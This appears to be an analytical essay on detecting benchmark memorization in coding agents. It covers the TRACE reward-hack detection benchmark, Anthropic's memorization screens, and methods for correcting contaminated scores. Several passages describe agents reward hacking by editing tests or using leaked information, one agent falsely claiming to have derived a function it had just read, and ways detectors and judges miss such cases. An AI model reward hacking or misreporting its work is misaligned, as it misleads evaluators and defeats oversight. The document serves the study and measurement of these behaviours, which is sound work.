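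*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a set of 517 logs of conversations between a user and a coding agent. Claude Code wrote the logs, and three software engineers checked them. Of these, 249 contain no reward hacking, and the rest cover 54 kinds of it, some of them subtle.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one log at a time and 63% when it read a group of logs together. The paper defines this score as macro F1, though it also describes the 63% as the share of hacks found. Macro F1 combines precision (the share of flagged logs that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the judge flags) into one number, does the same for the harmless logs, and averages the two. On an even mix of hacks and harmless logs, tossing a coin would score about 50%, so judging single logs was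 very hard for these models, and even 63% is a modest result.

The same score can result from very different kinds of error. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged logs one at a time, it never flagged a harmless log, but it missed most of the hacks. A detector with this pattern of errors would be bad for estimating how common recitation is, but it could be good for deciding which passes to remove if a false accusation is worse than a missed case.

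Groups probably helped because the judge could see what normal work looks like. Judges were also better at naming the kind of hack when most of the logs in a group were harmless. A recitation detector could likewise show the judge a suspicious run next to several runs by the same agent on unseen tasks. If the judge saw that the agent always skips tests, for example, it could treat a missing test as weaker evidence of recitation.

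Asking several models whether a log shows recitation could be little better than asking one. The three best judges gave the same verdict on 91% of the logs, although their accuracy was far below that, so they must have shared many of their mistakes.

The judges also trusted what users and agents said in the logs. They often cleared a run because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly explained what it was doing. Endor Labs' Mako case could mislead such a judge, because the agent claimed to have reasoned out a function that it had just read.

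TRACE is only an analogy, and recitation is probably harder to recognize than reward hacking. A judge can point to the action that makes up a reward hack, such as editing a test, but recitation leaves at most a detail with no source, and the judge has to search the whole log to confirm that the source is missing. The judges in TRACE were better at naming mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as the use of leaked information, which is closer to recitation. But a recitation judge can be given the reference patch for comparison, and models newer than those of January 2026 may read logs better.

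### New models and new scaffolds

A detector that works on the runs used to build it may have learned only those runs. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a trained classifier meant to recognize from an agent's actions that someone had planted false information in the agent's stored notes. The data contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table did as well as the classifier. The classifier did no better on combinations it had not seen than always guessing the more common answer.

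The same thing could easily happen here. Three yes-or-no signs have only eight combinations, so a detector built on them is itself a lookup table. That is fine if the table's probabilities hold for other tasks, which can be checked by testing the detector on whole tasks, and preferably whole projects, that were kept out of the data used to build it. If runs of django-11099 appear in both the building set and the test set, the detector can succeed by recognizing the task.

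Thresholds also need checking for each scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, Shu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds that solved similar shares of the tasks. In Claude Code, 50% of runs made at least five edits without first writing a structured plan, compared with 0.4% in OpenCode. Repeated reading of the same file was more common in OpenCode (44%) than in Claude Code (17%). Both scaffolds used the same model, so what it had memorized can't explain either difference. Shu and colleagues conclude that the definitions of their signs can be reused on a new benchmark, but that the thresholds need checking there.

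Further training can also shift the signs, even when it is unrelated to the benchmark. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) compares a model before and after training on office tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the trained model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many runs and started testing earlier. Its patches also changed more of the files in the reference patch, 3.08 per run compared with 2.69 before. A detector calibrated on the old version would count the extra testing as evidence of more careful work and the greater file overlap as evidence of better recall of where fixes go.

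A simple check for each new combination of model and scaffold is whether the detector's probabilities match how often recitation actually occurs. On unseen tasks every flag is an error, so the average probability of recitation should be close to zero. If the average is 15% for a new model, the detector is responding to that model's habits.

### Learning to look thorough

Developers increasingly train agents on how they work as well as on whether they succeed. This makes sense because careful habits catch mistakes, but it weakens any detector that treats them as a sign that the agent honestly derived its answer.

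*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewards an agent for its behaviour during a run and measures the effect on SWE-bench Verified with a small model, Qwen3-14B. After this training, the agent viewed a file from the reference patch before its first edit in 74.8% of runs, up from 73.3%. It also tested more after editing but made fewer searches. The changes are small, but they affect the actions that a recitation detector counts. Other training can have little effect on those actions. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), agents trained on a different selection of runs took fewer actions and reread fewer files, but the share of runs with a check after the last edit changed by only about one percentage point.

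If training rewards searching before editing, an agent will search before it edits a file it already remembers, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The problem gets worse if developers use the detector to choose training runs, because they would discard the recitations it catches and keep the ones it misses, and the next model would learn from those. A detector used for scoring should therefore stay out of training.

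Some evidence is harder to hide with extra steps, such as search terms that reveal what the agent already knows. On django-14725, an agent that begins by searching for `save_new_objects` is using a method name that appears in neither the issue nor anything it has read. The agent may simply know Django well, but the detector still shouldn't count the search as exploration. It should check whether the words in a query come from the issue or something the agent has read, just as it does for the details of a patch.

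A more demanding check is whether the agent's work affects its answer. Researchers could replay a run up to an informative test result, replace the result with a different but plausible one, and let the agent continue. A solver that relied on the test should investigate further or change the patch, while a reciter would be more likely to submit the remembered patch anyway. Solvers may also ignore a surprising result when they are confident in their reasoning, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on unseen tasks to learn how often that happens.

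## Does removing flagged runs give a fair score?

AI companies already use detectors like these to defend their scores, but they have not published the detectors' error rates. The most detailed example is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card reports a developer's tests of a new model). Mythos Preview scored far higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Anthropic removed the tasks that looked memorized to see whether the lead would remain.

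### Anthropic's screen

Anthropic had filtered its training data to keep benchmark solutions out, but still saw signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. On one task, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested a fix, but at the end it seemed to recall the reference patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. A detector that looked only for skipped tests would not have flagged that run.

The main detector is an auditor, itself a Claude model, that compares each patch with the reference patch and assigns a probability that the model being tested memorized it. The auditor looks for signs such as distinctive comments and code copied word for word where other approaches exist. It is instructed to discount overlap that a competent solver would produce. A separate rule-based check flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the reference.

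Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by every model and removed a task for all the models if either detector flagged any attempt at it, so it compared the models on the same tasks. Anthropic calls this conservative because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorized. But removing those tasks mostly takes passes away from the older models, which tends to widen Mythos Preview's lead.

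Any cut-off for the auditor's probability would be somewhat arbitrary, so Anthropic tried the whole range. A threshold of 1.0 keeps every task, and lower thresholds remove more. These are the scores with every task included:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
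| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic reports a substantial lead across the whole range of thresholds, though the curves become unstable when fewer than about 30 tasks are left. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out more generally that a filter can't produce a statistically significant difference between the full and filtered scores if it removes almost everything or almost nothing.

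Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. It admits that its detectors are imperfect and that identifying memorization afterwards is "inherently approximate". It also reports that, as it adds the flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stays roughly level while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models did not solve. So even on Anthropic's account, memorization may explain some of the lead.

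### The later system cards

Anthropic's next few cards don't repeat the analysis. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports 88.6% on Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the memorization screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 does the same for scores of 95.0% and 95.5%. That screening covered Mythos Preview and older models, so it can't show how much the newer ones memorized. The SWE-bench section of the card for Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.0%, no longer mentions the screening.

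Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon after Mythos Preview, for signs of memorization. It said in a footnote to the announcement that the improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when the flagged problems are excluded. The blog post *incomparable swe bench pro scores* complains that Anthropic published only the unfiltered SWE-bench Pro score, 64.3%, and didn't identify the flagged problems. The complaint is reasonable because nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim from the footnote alone.

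### A simulation of a misleading curve

The blog Philosophical Hacker published the objection that an imperfect detector could produce the threshold sweep's curve even if the whole gain came from memory. kmdupr33 published the simulation behind this objection as *anthropic-error*. It has 500 tasks, each with a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9. The older model passes about 80% of the tasks. The newer model passes the same tasks and about half of those the older model failed, so it scores about 90%. The extra passes represent memorized answers, so the code raises their memorization probability by 0.1 to 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9.

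In the simulation, memory accounts for the entire difference between the two models, but the curves look reassuring because they are nearly flat. Apart from random noise, the newer model stays at 89% to 90% at every threshold and the older one at 80%.

However, the code filters each model's tasks by that model's own probabilities, while Anthropic scored all the models on one common set. At a strict threshold, the simulation drops most of the memorized tasks for the newer model but keeps many of them for the older model, which is counted as failing them. On a common set, the newer model's expected lead would shrink from 10 points to about 4.5 at a threshold of 0.7, and to about 1 at a threshold of 0.3. Anthropic's method would therefore have exposed the memorization in this simulation.

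The objection still works if the auditor is worse than the simulated one, which gives memorized answers higher probabilities on average.

### An auditor that misses most recited runs

Suppose an older model derives fixes for 400 of 500 tasks. A newer model derives the same 400 and recites 50 more. They score 80% and 90%, and the newer model's lead comes entirely from recitation. The auditor catches only 10 of the 50 recited fixes and wrongly flags 30 of the 400 derived ones, the same 30 for both models.

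Removing the 40 flagged tasks leaves 460, of which the older model passes 370 (80.4%) and the newer one 410 (89.1%). The newer model's lead narrows by only 1.3 points, to 8.7, so a reader might well conclude that memory was unimportant.

Trying other thresholds may not help, because the auditor might not recognize some recitations at any setting. The other 40 recited patches might not look unusual to it because they are short and contain no arbitrary details. A stricter threshold would then remove them no faster than it removes honest work. If it removed half of each remaining group, the older model would pass 185 of 230 tasks and the newer one 205, and the lead would still be 8.7 points.

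For memory to explain Mythos Preview's whole lead, Anthropic's auditor would have had to miss roughly 62% or more of the model's extra passes on SWE-bench Verified and 73% or more on SWE-bench Pro. At the 0.7 threshold, the model still led by at least 9.6 points on Verified, with at least 85% of the tasks remaining. Its lead before filtering was 13.1 points, so at least 62% of its extra passes survived the filter (9.6 × 0.85 / 13.1). The same calculation gives at least 73% for Pro.

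The auditor could conceivably miss 62% of the recited tasks on Verified, where many fixes are short, but missing 73% on Pro is harder to believe because its longer changes give a reciting model more arbitrary details to copy. The auditor also had five chances to catch each recited task, since Mythos Preview attempted every task five times and one flagged attempt was enough to remove it. If the model recited the fix every time and the auditor's mistakes were independent, an auditor that missed 62% of the recited tasks would be catching only about 9% of the recited runs.

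The mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because a patch with no distinctive details could escape detection all five times. The auditor may also have memorized some of the same fixes as the model it was checking, and so might treat their odd details as natural. The sweep makes it unlikely that memory explains the whole lead on Pro, but memory could still explain a good part of it.

### Gains on private benchmarks

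Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. A model can't recite solutions it has never seen, so this evidence doesn't depend on the auditor.

But the discussion of memorization doesn't name these benchmarks or include their scores, and the size of the improvement matters. If Mythos Preview gained 5 points on private tasks of similar difficulty and 13 on Verified, it would have improved on both, but memory could account for much of the 8-point difference.

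*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis of public data, estimates that Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead on average on many good benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. Because SWE-bench Pro is public, the larger lead could come from memory, but it could also mean that the model is especially good at coding. Anthropic's unpublished scores would help to distinguish the two.

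### Which tasks the filter removes

Removing flagged tasks can distort a comparison even if no model recited anything. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, each with only one natural fix, and 60 hard ones. An older and a newer model each pass 95% of the easy tasks. The newer model passes 60% of the hard ones and the older model 40%, so they score 74% and 62% overall.

An auditor then mistakes 20 of the easy fixes for recitations because both models wrote the same patch as the developer. Without those tasks, the newer model scores 67.5% and the older one 52.5%, and the lead grows from 12 points to 15. The lead grows because the filtered benchmark has a larger share of hard tasks, where the newer model is better.

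Anthropic's instruction to discount unavoidable overlap should reduce this problem. In Anthropic's curves, the older models' pass rates fell when the flagged tasks were added back, which suggests that those tasks were harder than average for them. One explanation is memory, and another is that long fixes tend to be harder and also contain more text that could match the reference. In either case, filtering would make the benchmark easier for the older models.

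Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how much this kind of selection matters. They used Hubble, a set of paired language models. In each pair, one model saw some test questions during training and the other, otherwise identical, did not. The second model's score shows what the first would have scored without contamination.

The researchers made test sets in which 30% of the questions were contaminated and tried several ways of recovering the clean score. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the model had seen the contaminated questions at least 64 times.

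| Method | Random questions leaked | Easy questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to questions that look memorized | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every result with a prediction | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine results and predictions | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The second method is a gradual version of dropping flagged tasks. It halves the error when the leak is random. When the leaked questions are easy, the score is already nearly correct because the model would have answered them correctly anyway, and the method makes it much less accurate because the remaining questions are harder. When the leaked questions are hard, the remaining ones are too easy, and most of the error persists.

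It is hard to know which case applies. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for contamination in a model's internal activity, warns that its scores for individual questions are unreliable and plausibly depend on difficulty. Matching questions by difficulty requires uncontaminated reference models, but it is uncertain which models are uncontaminated.

### Four ways to correct a score

Evaluators can drop tasks with flagged runs, count flagged runs as failures, adjust the score for the detector's known error rates, or report results on a control set. The table shows the results of all four methods for the example in which the newer model recited 50 fixes. An ideal method would give both models 80%.

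| Method | Older model | Newer model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| Drop flagged tasks | 80.4% | 89.1% | 8.7 |
| Count flagged runs as failures | 74.0% | 82.0% | 8.0 |
| Adjust for known error rates | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Use an equally hard control set | about 80% | about 80% | about 0 |

**Counting flagged runs as failures** keeps every task in the benchmark, so the mix of tasks doesn't change. Endor Labs does this with recalled fixes, and Anthropic does it with looked-up answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. A Claude model reviews the transcripts for answers taken from web pages about the exam, and Anthropic marks the confirmed cases as wrong.

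The rule suits lookups because the log records the agent reading the answer. False alarms are a bigger problem with memory. In the example, the older model loses 6 points although it recited nothing. The rule also assumes that the agent would have failed without its memory, which can be badly wrong. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have passed most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up.

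**Adjusting for error rates** starts from a simple formula for the share of passing runs that are recited:

recited share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of recited runs that the auditor flags. In the example, the auditor flags 40 of the newer model's 450 passes, or 8.9%. The auditor has a false-positive rate of 7.5% and a detection rate of 20%. The formula gives a recited share of 11.1%, or 50 runs. Subtracting them lowers the score to 80%.

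With an auditor this weak, the rates have to be almost exactly right. If researchers estimated the false-positive rate at 6%, the formula would give 93 recited runs and a score of 71%, while an estimate of 8.9% would give no recited runs and a score of 90%. Correcting a score this way therefore requires a much better detector or a very large set of genuine runs for measuring false positives.

The formula also has nothing to say about whether the model would have passed anyway. The combined method that Wei and colleagues tested includes an estimate of that. For each question, it calculates

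*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

and then averages the results. Here *p* is the probability that the question was in the training data, *c* is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without having seen it, and *y* is the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If the question is probably clean, the actual result counts. If it is probably contaminated, the prediction mostly replaces it. For example, a correct answer with *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5 counts as 0.6.

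To calibrate *p*, Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test questions to the training data at known rates, which they call spiking. About ten spiked questions were enough, though the predictions of *c* needed several hundred clean questions. With light contamination, the correction gave a slightly larger error than no correction (2.3 points against 1.8).

This is the most principled correction of the four, but only a model's developer can spike its training data. The experiment used exact copies of exam questions and a fairly small model. A coding agent may learn a fix from many sources, and predicting whether it could have derived that fix is probably harder than predicting an exam answer.

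**Reporting scores on a control set** avoids the need to detect recitation. One way to build such a set is to rewrite public questions, as Anthropic did for CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts. Most of its questions and answers were in the training data. Anthropic changed 100 of the questions so that the correct answer was different, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that memory had contributed little. For MMMU-Pro, another contaminated benchmark, Anthropic could not easily write equivalent questions and left the score out of the card.

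However, rewriting questions can change their difficulty. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, than on the originals. Without a clean model for comparison, this drop would have looked like memorization. Similarly, the higher scores on the rewritten CharXiv questions could mean that those questions were a little easier.

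Xiao and Cheng also argue that correction is less important when only the ranking matters. If every model has memorized a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores are too high but the order is right. They compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, and no model moved by more than three places. A model that researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to one of these benchmarks fell 17 places. But these were older models answering exam questions, and they varied widely in ability. The best coding agents are closer together, so it would take less extra memorization to change their order.

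The other way to build a control set is to write new tasks. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 10.0 points on the public benchmark and 9.8 on the new one, which is good evidence that its improvement did not come from remembering more public fixes. This comparison is simpler and more convincing than a threshold sweep because it doesn't require judging individual patches.

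The comparison between companies is very different, with GPT-5.6 Sol last of the four on SWE-bench Pro and first on DeepSWE. Memory or lookups may have helped the Claude models more on Pro, or GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at DeepSWE's longer tasks. The companies may also have used different scaffolds. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, and the order of the top three is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of almost 14 points over Opus 4.8 is much less likely to be due to chance. To find out whether memory caused the reversal, researchers could run both models in the same scaffold, without network access or version history, on old and new tasks of matched length and difficulty.
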